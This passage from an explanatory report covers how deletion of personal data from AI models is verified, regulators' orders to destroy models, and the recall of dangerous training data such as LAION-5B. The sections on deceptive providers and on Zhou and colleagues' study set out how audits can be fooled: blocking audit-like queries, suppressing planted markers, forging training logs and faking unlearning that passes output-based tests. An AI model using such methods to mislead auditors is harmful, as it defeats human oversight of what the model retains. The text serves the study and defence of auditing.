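With ε = 0.1, a test with a 1% false alarm rate could therefore flag the adjusted model at most about 1.1% of the time, and a positive result would raise a 50% probability to at most 52.5%. The test in the worked example, with rates of 10% and 1%, would require an ε of at least ln 10, or about 2.3. With ε = 5, the ratio of the two rates could be as high as 148. A checker should therefore ask for the value of ε, because the word "certified" alone guarantees very little.

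To check a certificate, an auditor has to confirm that the vendor trained and adjusted the model exactly as the proof requires, including any random noise. The auditor needs access to the weights and usually to details of the training. The model's outputs aren't enough, because the certificate's bound concerns the probabilities of all the models the procedure might have produced, and the auditor sees only one.

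Xue and colleagues rate these methods highly for rigour but poorly for practicality. Their survey's language example covers only "bag-of-words" models, which ignore word order. Even a perfect proof about a method doesn't show that the vendor used it.

### Replaying or proving the training

An auditor with access to the training records can check directly what went into the model. In a scheme called proof of unlearning, the provider logs the weights, the batch of data and the update rule at each step. The auditor repeats the steps and checks two conditions:

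‖wₜ − gₜ(wₜ₋₁, dₜ)‖ ≤ tolerance

dₜ ∩ F = ∅

Here wₜ is the weights after step t, gₜ is the update rule, dₜ is the batch and F is the forget set. The first condition requires that repeating the step produce weights close to the logged ones, and the second requires that the batch contain none of the 40 messages.

The scheme takes a lot of storage because it may need a full checkpoint for every step. It also creates a privacy problem, because an auditor confirming one patient's deletion has to process everyone else's transcripts.

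The tolerance makes forgery possible because different batches can change the weights in almost the same way. A provider could train on the patient's messages and log other messages in their place. Xue and colleagues describe work by Thudi and co-authors in which such false entries reproduced the real steps to within about one part in a million. Bit-for-bit replay, which Abdullah X achieved on one processor, needs no tolerance, so it should be much harder to forge a log that passes.

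#### Cryptographic proofs

The survey also covers a system by Eisenhofer and co-authors that replaces the auditor's replay with a cryptographic proof. The provider records its data and training steps in a chain of hashes, which makes later changes to the record detectable. It then produces a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short proof that it performed a computation correctly, which the auditor can check without repeating the training. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing about the transcripts.

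#### Hardware-backed proofs

Weng and co-authors rely on protected hardware, Intel's Software Guard Extensions. The processor runs the training in an isolated area where the provider can't easily tamper with the computation or its records. The auditor has to trust the hardware but doesn't have to rely on the provider's claims. The system works only with SISA, the sharded training method.

Xue and colleagues consider both approaches too demanding for most large systems. Eisenhofer and co-authors tested theirs on linear and logistic regression and on neural networks, all far smaller than a language model with billions of weights. A proof also covers only the computation. If a second copy of a message sits in the training set under another number, the vendor can produce a valid proof that it left out the 40 listed transcripts, even though it still trained on that message. The proof would not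 show that the vendor had switched off the old model either.

#### A model with the audit built in

Hendrix and colleagues designed their own system, TrustErase, so that an auditor can check which "forgetting" setting a published model uses. An ordinary LoRA add-on changes a weight matrix by the product BA. TrustErase inserts a secret matrix C between them, giving BCA, and each version of C makes the model forget something different. Before publication, the developer splits C in two and folds the halves into the neighbouring matrices, producing B′ and A′. An auditor who holds the private originals can recover it:

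Ĉ = B⁺B′A′A⁺

where ⁺ marks a matrix's pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. If Ĉ is close enough to the registered C, the developer released the version it promised.

Hendrix and colleagues tested this on small image datasets. The check confirms only a setting, which the developer can change without retraining. The developer trains A and B on all the data, including any data later "forgotten", so the weights still depend on that data.

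### When the provider wants to deceive the auditor

Many of these tests work only if the provider cooperates. Xue and colleagues also consider a dishonest provider that wants to keep the benefit of the data while appearing to have deleted it. This provider controls the whole pipeline, so it can alter the training data, the logs and the final model.

Such a provider can evade tests of outputs by blocking queries that look like an audit or by training the model to stop responding to planted markers. It can also blur the model's outputs so that membership tests find nothing, or make the model perform badly on the deleted records as if it had forgotten them. All of these methods change the outputs but leave what the model learned in place. Training logs can be forged as described above, and the best defences against that are the computationally demanding proofs.

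A provider can more simply run several tests and publish only the results that make it look good, since there is no agreed definition of successful forgetting.

An auditor can make deception harder by choosing the tests, keeping them secret until the vendor has submitted its model, and sending some queries through an ordinary customer account. Using that account won't help if the vendor has kept a list of the patient's messages and checks incoming queries against it.

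### Auditing the model's internal computation

In a November 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues measured how easily a provider can fool tests that check only a model's outputs. They prepared models that gave the answers expected after unlearning but still processed the deleted images internally as before. Three output-based tests accepted these fakes 97.0% of the time when the request covered a whole category of images, and 97.7% when it covered individual images. Faking the deletion took less than ten seconds, while retraining took almost 20 minutes.

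Their proposed remedy, representation unlearning verification (RUV), compares the inside of the model before and after the claimed deletion. An image classifier converts a picture into successive lists of numbers before it chooses a label. For each deleted image, the auditor measures how much the new model differs from the old one in four respects:

- which units respond, and which respond most strongly;
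- the direction of the whole list of numbers;
- which other images have the most similar lists;
- how well the image still fits in with others that have the same label.

Any update to a model changes some of these measurements, so the auditor also takes them for an equal number of images that the provider was supposed to keep. The auditor then shuffles the labels "deleted" and "kept" 1,000 times to see how much the groups can differ by chance. To pass, the second-largest of the model's four differences must exceed the second-largest difference in about 95% of the shuffles, so a large difference in only one measurement is not enough.

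Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. For whole categories, it accepted genuine unlearning 98.9% of the time and rejected 99.5% of the fakes. For individual images, it accepted genuine unlearning 94.9% of the time and rejected 99.8% of the fakes. The best of the other tests accepted genuine unlearning five to six percentage points less often.

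These results are impressive, but "genuine unlearning" includes several approximate methods. A pass therefore shows that someone probably ran an unlearning method on the right images, but some of the images' influence may remain. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the requested images, RUV still accepted the deletion 84% of the time when the request covered a category and 65% of the time when it covered individual images.

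Small requests are also harder to check. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for individual images fell from 95.7% when the request covered 10% of the training data to 80.6% when it covered 1%, or 500 images. A request covering one patient's 40 messages would presumably be even harder to check.

The auditor needs both models, the deleted records, a sample of the retained ones and software that faithfully reports the model's internal numbers. The vendor would therefore have to keep its old model until the audit was over. The researchers argue that faking the internal changes would take a provider at least as much work as doing the unlearning properly, but they didn't test RUV against a provider that tried to fake them. They also tested only image classifiers, so nobody knows yet how well RUV would work on a language model.

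### PANAME, a shared toolkit for testing models

Few companies could build tests like these themselves. CNIL, the French data protection authority, said it launched its auditing project in June 2025 because the research is scattered, the code is mostly written for experiments, and there is no common standard. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) sets out an 18-month plan for a shared software library for auditing the privacy of AI models. PEReN, a French government unit that specialises in digital regulation, leads the development. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, the research project IPoP provides scientific leadership, and CNIL handles the legal side.

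Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that the partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026. About thirty companies had tried it beforehand, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library covers five steps, from connecting to a model to producing a report, and can work with only the model's outputs or with access to its internals.

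PANAME offers two kinds of test besides membership inference. In attribute inference, the tester knows part of a record and tries out values for the rest. For the patient, the tester could give the model the street and the daughter's name and compare the probabilities it assigns to different drugs. In reconstruction, the tester tries to regenerate the record. With a face recognition model, for example, the tester can start from random pixels and adjust them step by step until the model classifies the image as a particular person with high confidence. The result is often blurred but recognisable.

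PANAME is mainly meant to help developers judge whether a model is anonymous, which is the subject of CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Confirming one person's deletion is a narrower task. The vendor could run PANAME on its old and new models with the 40 messages as targets, though some of the tests need shadow models. During the trial phase, CNIL treated the tests as scientific research and barred participants from basing decisions about individuals on the results.

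According to Data Governance Signal, the partners stress that a clean result doesn't rule out leaks. A common toolkit would still make it easier to compare companies' results and harder for a company to invent a test it is sure to pass.

### Why checking gets harder with each hop

An auditor of the vendor's model could in principle have the clinic's transcripts, a retrained model and the vendor's training logs, but auditors of models further down the chain don't have these.

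The second firm has never had the patient's messages, so it can't test its student for them. A membership test also fits the student poorly. The student never trained on the messages, so the correct answer is always "not a member", whatever it learned from the vendor's answers. Signs of membership can pass from a teacher to a student, but probably in weaker form. If the detection rate fell from 10% to 2% and the false alarm rate stayed at 1%, a negative result would lower a 50% probability only to 49.7%.

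There is no reference model either. Retraining the student without the messages would change nothing, because they were never in its training data. The student should instead be compared with one trained on answers from a clean version of the vendor's model, meaning one trained without the messages. The merged model should be compared with a merge that uses this clean student. A different company would have to produce each of these models.

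Anyone can download the merged model and examine its weights, but there may be no record of how the hobbyist made it. The vendor has the best records, but outsiders can see only its model's answers. A canary planted by the clinic could reach the student only if it survived in those answers, and synthetic text carries much weaker traces of the training data than the model that wrote it.

The methods in Xue and colleagues' survey check one provider's model at a time, but companies could link such checks together. A firm that trains its model on answers from a vendor's model could prove that it used only answers from a particular version. As evidence of deletion, that proof would be no stronger than the vendor's evidence about that version.

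### What a credible deletion statement should contain

A company that writes "we have deleted your data" may mean only that it deleted the files. A more credible statement would deal separately with the stored copies and with each model, and for each model it would give:

- the exact version, identified by a hash of its weights, and whether anyone still runs or holds an earlier one;
- how the data reached the model, for example through direct training, inherited weights or another model's answers;
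- what the company did, whether that was retraining, adjusting the weights, adding an output filter or nothing;
- for retraining, the starting model and the log or proof that an auditor checked;
- for tests, the number of records, the detection and false alarm rates, and every result, including the bad ones;
- who did the checking, what they had access to and who chose the tests;
- who received the model or its outputs, and when the company notified them.

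Someone should also sign the statement that the deletion was carried out. Companies sometimes certify deletions to an authority, as the AI company Clarifai did to the US Federal Trade Commission. A signature gives the authority someone to hold responsible if the statement is false, though it isn't technical evidence.

For the invented chain, honest statements might look like this.

| Model | What its owner could state | Evidence to attach |
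|---|---|---|
| Vendor's old model | Withdrawn, with one sealed copy kept for the audit | Withdrawal date, and a deadline for deleting the copy |
| Vendor's new model | Fine-tuned again from the open-weight model, without the 40 transcripts | Hash of the weights, and a training log that an independent auditor has replayed |
| Second firm's student | Trained on answers from the vendor's old model and not yet corrected | The model version behind each saved answer |
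| Hobbyist's merged model | Made partly from the uncorrected student, with unknown influence from the patient's data | Names and versions of both parent models |

The statements about the student and the merged model are unsatisfying, but the patient can act on them because they identify who still has something to correct. None of the four statements needs to include the patient's name or anything from the messages. The vendor can send the clinic the list of 40 random numbers privately and publish only the model versions.

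## Orders to destroy whole models

If the vendor never had the right to train on the messages, a data protection authority can demand more than the patient can. It may issue a model destruction order, which requires a company to delete a whole model because of the data used to train it. Such an order avoids most of the difficulties of unlearning, because nobody has to find the 40 messages in the weights, choose between retraining and adjustment, or measure what remains. The authority only has to establish that the company used the data to build the model.

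The cases so far concern unlawful collection or sharing of data that affected very large numbers of people. None enforced a single person's deletion request, but they matter to the patient as the best evidence of how far down a chain of models an authority will follow the data.

### Everalbum and the first orders

The US company Everalbum made a photo storage app called Ever. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the company used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Ever AI and later Paravision. It also kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about both practices. Everalbum agreed to settle in January 2021.

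The settlement defined what Everalbum had to delete as every model or algorithm "developed in whole or in part using" biometric data that the company had collected from Ever's users (quoted in Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021). The FTC's complaint alleged that Everalbum had mixed faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets. Because the definition included the words "or in part", a model had to be deleted even if most of its training images came from the public datasets.

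Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He complained that commissioners had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep technology that got much of its value from the data. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* reproduces his statement.

The FTC had imposed a similar requirement before Everalbum's, although lawyers at the time described Everalbum's as the first of its kind. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* points to the final 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that gathered Facebook users' data through an app. That order covered "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations", that came from the data. Cambridge Analytica was already insolvent and had little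 left to lose, while Everalbum was still selling facial recognition.

The order bound only Everalbum. It also left open whether such an order destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only one implementation of them, a question the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) raised. If the rights survive, a company that still has its code and engineers could use what it learned from building the first model to train a similar one on photos it may lawfully use. It would still lose the original weights and the time spent training them.

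The other question is whether the order covers derived models. A version of the model fine-tuned on new photos would fall within the definition, since it starts from weights trained partly on the users' photos. A student model trained only on the old model's answers is a harder case. A regulator could say that the company developed it "in part using" the photos, though indirectly, while the company could reply that the student's training data included none of them.

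Enforcement relied mostly on Everalbum's own reports. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* notes that the order imposed reporting and compliance duties for 20 years.

### Orders that make a company tell others to delete

Several later FTC orders also required companies to delete algorithms. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms it had derived from data its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission. But that order, like Everalbum's, applied to what the company itself held.

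A few orders have extended deletion to data that a company had already shared with others. In 2023 the FTC required GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to direct third parties to delete health data the two companies had shared with them. These third parties included advertising platforms such as Facebook. The orders didn't address any models that the recipients might have trained on the data.

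The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged many customers. An order in December 2023 required the company to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

This is the closest American equivalent to passing a deletion request down a chain of models. But the company's message, like a notice under Article 19 of the GDPR, doesn't itself require the recipients to delete anything.

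### Kakao Pay, Apple and Alipay

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), went directly to the company that had built the model. It decided the case, which involved three companies, on 22 January 2025 (PIPC, 2025).

Kakao Pay is a Korean mobile wallet that people can use to pay in Apple's App Store. Apple hired Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to calculate a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score for how likely each customer was to have enough money for a purchase. Kakao Pay sent its users' data directly to Alipay, which used it to calculate the scores, and Apple requested the ones it needed.

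There were two flows of data, neither with proper consent.

| | To build the model | To calculate the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July 2018 | 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024 |
| Frequency | Three transfers | Every day |
| Users | About 16 million | About 40 million in total |

The data comprised 24 types of information. Some, such as hashed phone numbers and email addresses, identified the user. Others recorded when the user joined, the account balance, and how many top-ups, payments and transfers the user had made in the past seven days. Kang (2026), in *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized… Fintech Industry on Edge*, puts the total at 54.2 billion pieces of information, or roughly 1,350 per user.

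Kakao Pay also sent data on Android users, who had no App Store purchases for Apple to assess. Fewer than 20% of Kakao Pay's registered users had Apple devices.

The commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million) for transferring the data without consent. It fined Apple about 2.4 billion won ($1.68 million), nearly all of it for failing to tell users about the transfer abroad. Alipay paid no fine, but the commission ordered it to destroy the scoring model to "address the root cause" of the violations.

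#### Why removing the data would have left nothing

Alipay used the daily data to update the model as well as to calculate scores, so both flows of data influenced the model. The commission found that Kakao Pay was the only Korean payment service linked to Apple accounts whose scores were calculated through Alipay's system. If the Korean model had no other source of training data, which the announcement implies but doesn't state, the forget set was the entire training set.

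Exact unlearning would then have required Alipay to retrain on the remaining records, but there were none, so destroying the model was equivalent to unlearning the data. The two were different for Everalbum, because retraining on the public faces alone would have produced a working model.

The commission's action covered the model that Alipay built with Kakao Pay's data, but the announcement doesn't mention any order for Apple to delete the scores it had already received from that model. Apple had to correct its privacy policy and publish the sanctions.

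#### The court's view of the scores

Kakao Pay sued to overturn the sanctions against it and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. It argued that it had only outsourced a task to Alipay, which wouldn't have required the same consent. The court held that users had agreed to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court found this consent didn't cover the transfer or the scoring.

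*Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* (Asia Business Daily) reports that the judges also treated Alipay as Apple's contractor, which meant that Kakao Pay had in effect given the data to Apple. Apple saw only scores, but *카카오페이 판결 후폭풍…금융권 위수탁 관행 흔들린다* (박, 2026) reports that the court treated the scores and the hashed data as substantially the same information, even though they were conceptually distinct.

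That reasoning could matter for chains of models, because it treats a system's output as a disclosure of its input. It wouldn't extend easily to the hypothetical clinic, because each NSF score was about one identifiable customer, whereas hardly any of the answers the second firm bought from the vendor would be about the patient.

Kakao Pay has appealed. Kang reports that it also faces a fine of about 13 billion won from South Korea's financial regulator and a police investigation over the same transfers.

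#### Whether Alipay destroyed the model

There is no public confirmation that Alipay complied, and no report that it appealed. Kakao Pay's lawsuit concerned the sanctions against Kakao Pay.

In December 2025, after a general review of compliance with its orders, the commission announced that companies had carried out 103 of 108 orders and recommendations or submitted plans to do so, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). MLex's *South Korea flags 95% follow-through on privacy corrective orders* (2025) reports that the review covered measures with deadlines between October 2024 and June 2025. Alipay's deadline may well fall in that period, but the published examples don't include Alipay.

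The outcome of the most ambitious order of this kind is therefore not public. Korean users can't check it themselves, because the model ran on the systems of a foreign company that most of them didn't know had their data.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In an American case that took far longer, the order did not cover the company that had the models. In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, head of the image recognition company Clarifai, emailed a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data" (quoted in The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026).

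OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that Humor Rainbow, which runs OkCupid, gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing and provided no service in return. The companies had no formal agreement, and Clarifai could use the photos without restriction, although OkCupid's privacy policy promised not to share personal data outside a few listed categories.

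The FTC began investigating after the New York Times reported on the photos in 2019. According to the complaint, OkCupid told worried users that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was "false". Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that in May 2022 the FTC had to ask a court to make Match, OkCupid's owner, hand over documents. The settlement came on 30 March 2026.

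#### What the order requires

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) binds Humor Rainbow and an affiliate, Match Group Americas. Neither company admits or denies the allegations. The order bars them from misrepresenting how they handle OkCupid users' data or what their privacy settings do. They must keep certain records and report changes in their business for 10 years, and the order expires after 20 years.

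The word "delete" appears once in the order, in the ban on misrepresentation. The order doesn't require anyone to destroy a photo or a model. It doesn't even require OkCupid to ask Clarifai to do so, though the FTC had required Rite Aid to make that kind of request. Clarifai isn't a defendant. The FTC also didn't impose a fine, because it has no power to do so for a first violation of this type.

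#### What rests on Clarifai's word

Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted any such models and hadn't shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

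The certificate is some evidence, but Clarifai has published no list of the models, no dates for when it used them and no outside audit. The statement about third parties also concerns only the data, and a company can license a model without sharing the photos it was trained on.

"Models trained on the data" may also cover fewer models than Everalbum's "in whole or in part". In eleven years, a company could fine-tune a model, use it to label new images and train its successors on those labels. The Next Web says it is unknown whether any of the models survive elsewhere through licensing or in derived models. No order requires Clarifai to look for any that do.

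### Europe's unused power

European authorities have the power to order the destruction of a model. Dissent (2024), in *What Happens If an AI Model Is Developed*, reposts a summary by the lawyer Odia Kagan of the measures that the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lists for unlawful training:

- a fine;
- a temporary limit on processing;
- erasure of the part of the dataset that the developer processed unlawfully;
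- deletion of particular people's data, whether or not they have asked for it;
- erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both.

The last of these has to be proportionate. An authority should consider the risk to the people concerned, how serious the breach is, how much personal data is involved, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could retrain the model instead. After the Korean decision, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min wrote in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that European authorities had in practice concentrated on the underlying data.

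The most prominent European case against a model developer also produced no order to delete a model. On 2 November 2024 the Italian authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million after finding, among other breaches, that the company had no adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

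On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, one lead authority handles cross-border cases against a company established in the EU. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court disagreed and held that the Garante should have passed the entire case to the Irish authority.

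Whether the training was lawful is therefore still undecided, and the Irish authority could in theory take up the question. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) says that the Garante's decision was the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period, and that regulators have achieved more through pressure than through final decisions. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed nearly a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

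This was arguably better for Meta's users than a destruction order. When a user objects before training, the company only has to leave some records out, and it has no derived models to find.

### How far each case reached

| Case | Trigger | Who was under orders | What happened to the models | Evidence of deletion | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Deceptive use of customers' photos | The company that collected the photos and built the models | It had to delete all those built even partly from the photos | Reports to the FTC | About 3 years |
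| Kakao Pay | Transfer of data without consent | Alipay, which received the data | Alipay had to destroy one scoring model | None in public | Nearly 7 years |
| OkCupid | Sharing that broke a privacy promise | OkCupid and an affiliate, but not Clarifai | No order; Clarifai says it deleted them | Clarifai's certificate | Over 11 years |
| OpenAI in Italy | Training without a legal basis, and other breaches | OpenAI, until the annulment | Nothing | Not applicable | 2 years from ChatGPT's launch |

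The delay runs from the first known use or transfer of the data to the order or, for OkCupid, to Clarifai's certificate.

In the invented chain, an order like the one against OkCupid would require the clinic to stop misleading its patients but let the vendor keep its model. An order like Everalbum's would require the vendor to destroy its model, but the student and the merged model would stay online. If the order included a clause like Rite Aid's, the vendor would also have to write to the second firm, which it knows as a customer.

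The Korean approach could reach the student directly, but only if the authority learned of the second firm, for instance from the vendor's customer records. None of these orders would reach the hobbyist unless someone had already traced the merged model.

### The case for destruction

The main argument for ordering a company to destroy a model is deterrence. Kakao Pay's privacy fine was about 10 US cents for each of its 40 million users, which a large company could treat as a cost of doing business. Min argues that deleting a model takes away the asset the developer hoped to profit from. The World Privacy Forum similarly argues that letting a company keep the model is unfair, because the company also keeps what it gained by breaking the rules.

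Destroying a model is also simple, because nobody has to establish what it memorised, a step that CNIL's approach to individual requests requires. Destruction removes the general improvements the model gained from the data, which suppression leaves in place.

The threat of an order to destroy a model deters a company less the later the order is likely to arrive. Suppose a model earns the same amount each year for five years and then becomes obsolete. An order after three years and four months takes away the last third of its earnings, while an order in the sixth year takes away none. If only one company in five gets caught, the expected loss from the earlier order is a fifth of a third, or less than 7% of the model's total earnings.

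The delays in the table are about that long. Destroying a model would hurt a company more if it still relied on the model and kept updating it, as Alipay did for years. Otherwise, a regulator that takes a decade to act needs to add a large fine or recover the profits for the penalty to matter.

### The case against it

Everalbum's "in whole or in part" is workable for a facial recognition company with a few datasets. Applied strictly to a large language model, it could condemn almost all of them. If a developer uses 1,000 sources and each has an independent 0.5% chance of containing unlawfully collected data, the chance that at least one does is

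1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

An authority would have to destroy nearly every such model or choose among them on other grounds. The EDPB's proportionality test supplies some grounds, but applying it removes much of the simplicity of ordering whole models destroyed.

Destroying a model may also harm customers who did nothing wrong. If the vendor had to delete its model overnight, even hospitals that had carefully checked its origins would lose their transcription service, and doctors might miss messages from patients. This seems a good reason to allow a transition period, but a weak one for letting the vendor keep the model. The vendor can retrain on lawful transcripts, move its customers to the new model and then destroy the old one. A developer that would need a huge training run to replace its model has a stronger case for a less drastic remedy.

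Korean banks and payment firms routinely send data to outside specialists for fraud detection and AI services. Industry sources told Asia Business Daily that companies might have to redesign these arrangements if courts treat outsourcing as disclosure to a third party. Their objection is mostly to the consent rules, not the order against Alipay. But a foreign supplier that could lose its model because a client failed to get consent has good reason to demand proof of consent first, which would also protect the client's customers.

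The threat of destruction could also discourage developers from keeping good records, because a log of every dataset gives an authority the evidence it needs to order a model destroyed. A developer without logs can say that nobody knows what data went into the model. Authorities could counter this by treating the failure to keep records as a separate breach and by letting developers with good records retrain only the affected models.

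Destroying a model also does not guarantee that the data's influence is gone, since hidden copies of the weights, student models and saved answers may remain.

Destroying a model makes most sense when unlawful data forms a large part of the training set and the company can build a lawful replacement. One patient's 40 messages are only a small part of a training set made up of transcripts from many clinics. But if the vendor had no right to train on this patient's messages, it probably had no right to train on the other patients' messages either. The patient might therefore achieve more by complaining to the authority about the whole dataset than by asking for the 40 messages to be deleted.

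## Recalling dangerous training data

The destruction orders so far concerned data that companies had obtained or shared improperly. Even lawfully obtained data can be dangerous because of what a model can do after training on it. Suppose a university laboratory publishes measurements of a dangerous virus to help vaccine researchers. Developers download the measurements, train models on them and publish some of the weights. A year later the laboratory decides that the measurements could help someone cause an outbreak, and wants to recall them.

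As with the patient's messages, a recall would mean passing on the notice, deleting the stored copies and removing the data's influence on trained models. But it would have a different aim and need a much higher success rate.

### How a recall differs from a deletion request

The patient wants 40 particular messages to have no effect on a model, while the laboratory wants models not to have a particular ability, whatever data they learned it from. A model retrained without the laboratory's measurements could still learn the same things from journal articles or another laboratory's data. If five sources each teach the ability well enough, a model trained without four of them will still have it.

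This difference makes checking easier in one respect, because anyone can test a model for a dangerous ability directly, without having the original data or knowing how the model learned it. The hard part is writing a safe test that measures the real danger.

Deletion requests also depend on someone like the patient having a reason to complain. Virus measurements aren't about an identifiable person, so the GDPR gives nobody a right to have them erased. The people an outbreak would harm don't know in advance that they would be among its victims, so the publisher or a government has to notice the problem and act.

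Surviving copies also matter more for dangerous data than for personal data. Suppose 1,000 people hold the data and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. On average ten copies would remain, which would be a great improvement for personal data. The chance that no copy remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The people who ignore the request may also be the ones the laboratory is most worried about. A recall could still help by making the data harder to find for anyone who doesn't already have it.

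Finally, the notice itself can do harm. A public appeal to delete virus measurements reveals to everyone which measurements an expert considers dangerous, whereas an appeal to delete a patient's messages needn't reveal their contents.

### The attempted recall of LAION-5B

The closest case to a real recall involved illegal images. LAION-5B, from the non-profit research organisation LAION, is an index of links and captions for about 5.8 billion images on the web. Developers used the links to download the images and train image generators on them. Generators trained on LAION's data include Stable Diffusion and Google's Parti and Imagen, according to The Decoder.

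An early warning had little effect. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, someone flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face in August 2022, and an engineer who had worked on the index replied in March 2023 that the link was dead. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published the results of a systematic search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the search found more than 3,200 suspected images, and 404 Media reported that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

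#### Withdrawing and cleaning the index

On 19 December 2023, LAION took down the index and every derived version it could reach. LAION (2024) says it also urged all users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. It complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Computer security researchers usually warn the affected organisation privately so that it can act first, which seems sensible for dangerous datasets too.

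Withdrawing the index didn't delete any images, because LAION had never hosted them. Anyone who had downloaded them through the links still had copies. Stanford's researchers warned that a downloaded set probably included thousands of illegal images. About 1,000 of the links still worked more than a year after LAION assembled the index.

To clean the index, LAION used lists of hashes from Stanford and two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The two organisations' lists alone contained about 16 million hashes of known images and links. LAION had already hashed the images in its own index in early 2023, for a different security purpose, so it could compare the lists without anyone opening an image. It removed 2,236 links (0.000038% of the index), many of them probably dead. The method works only for images the organisations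 already know about.

LAION had hoped to bring the index back in January 2024 but did not release the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, until 30 August. It now requires people to state their affiliation before downloading it.

The release also made it harder to identify the 2,236 links by comparing the two versions. LAION removed them along with about 65 million others that its filters flagged as likely to be explicit and whose captions looked suspicious, so only about one removed link in 29,000 was on the organisations' lists. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links led to illegal images.

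#### The models already trained on it

LAION had no control over the models, and cleaning its index changed none of them. Thiel's report included recommendations for altering existing models and for the sites that host them. When the cleaned version came out, Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the affected models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That same week, the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of a model it no longer maintained. The removal came more than eight months after the findings and couldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

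Retraining every model on LAION's cleaned index might not have been enough. Fortune reported that until Stanford's search, researchers had thought image generators produced abusive images by combining what they had learned from different kinds of legal images. A model that can do this may keep the ability even if the illegal images are removed from its training data. This may be why LAION also offers a stricter version, for which it removed 176 million links to exclude most of the sexual content.

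The LAION recall had advantages that the university laboratory would lack. Because the images were illegal almost everywhere, few users had a reason to defend keeping them. Experts had also already catalogued many of the images, whereas nobody keeps a comparable list of dangerous biological data.

### Filtering data before training

A developer that keeps dangerous documents out of training never has to remove their influence. The most thorough public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, varying mainly how strictly they filtered it.

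The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for words typical of the unwanted subject, and the second uses a small classifier to judge documents that contain at least two of these words. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* says the word list has about 6,000 terms and the filter checked more than 400 million documents. The word search cleared over 90% of them, so the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

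The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

#### What the filtered models could still do

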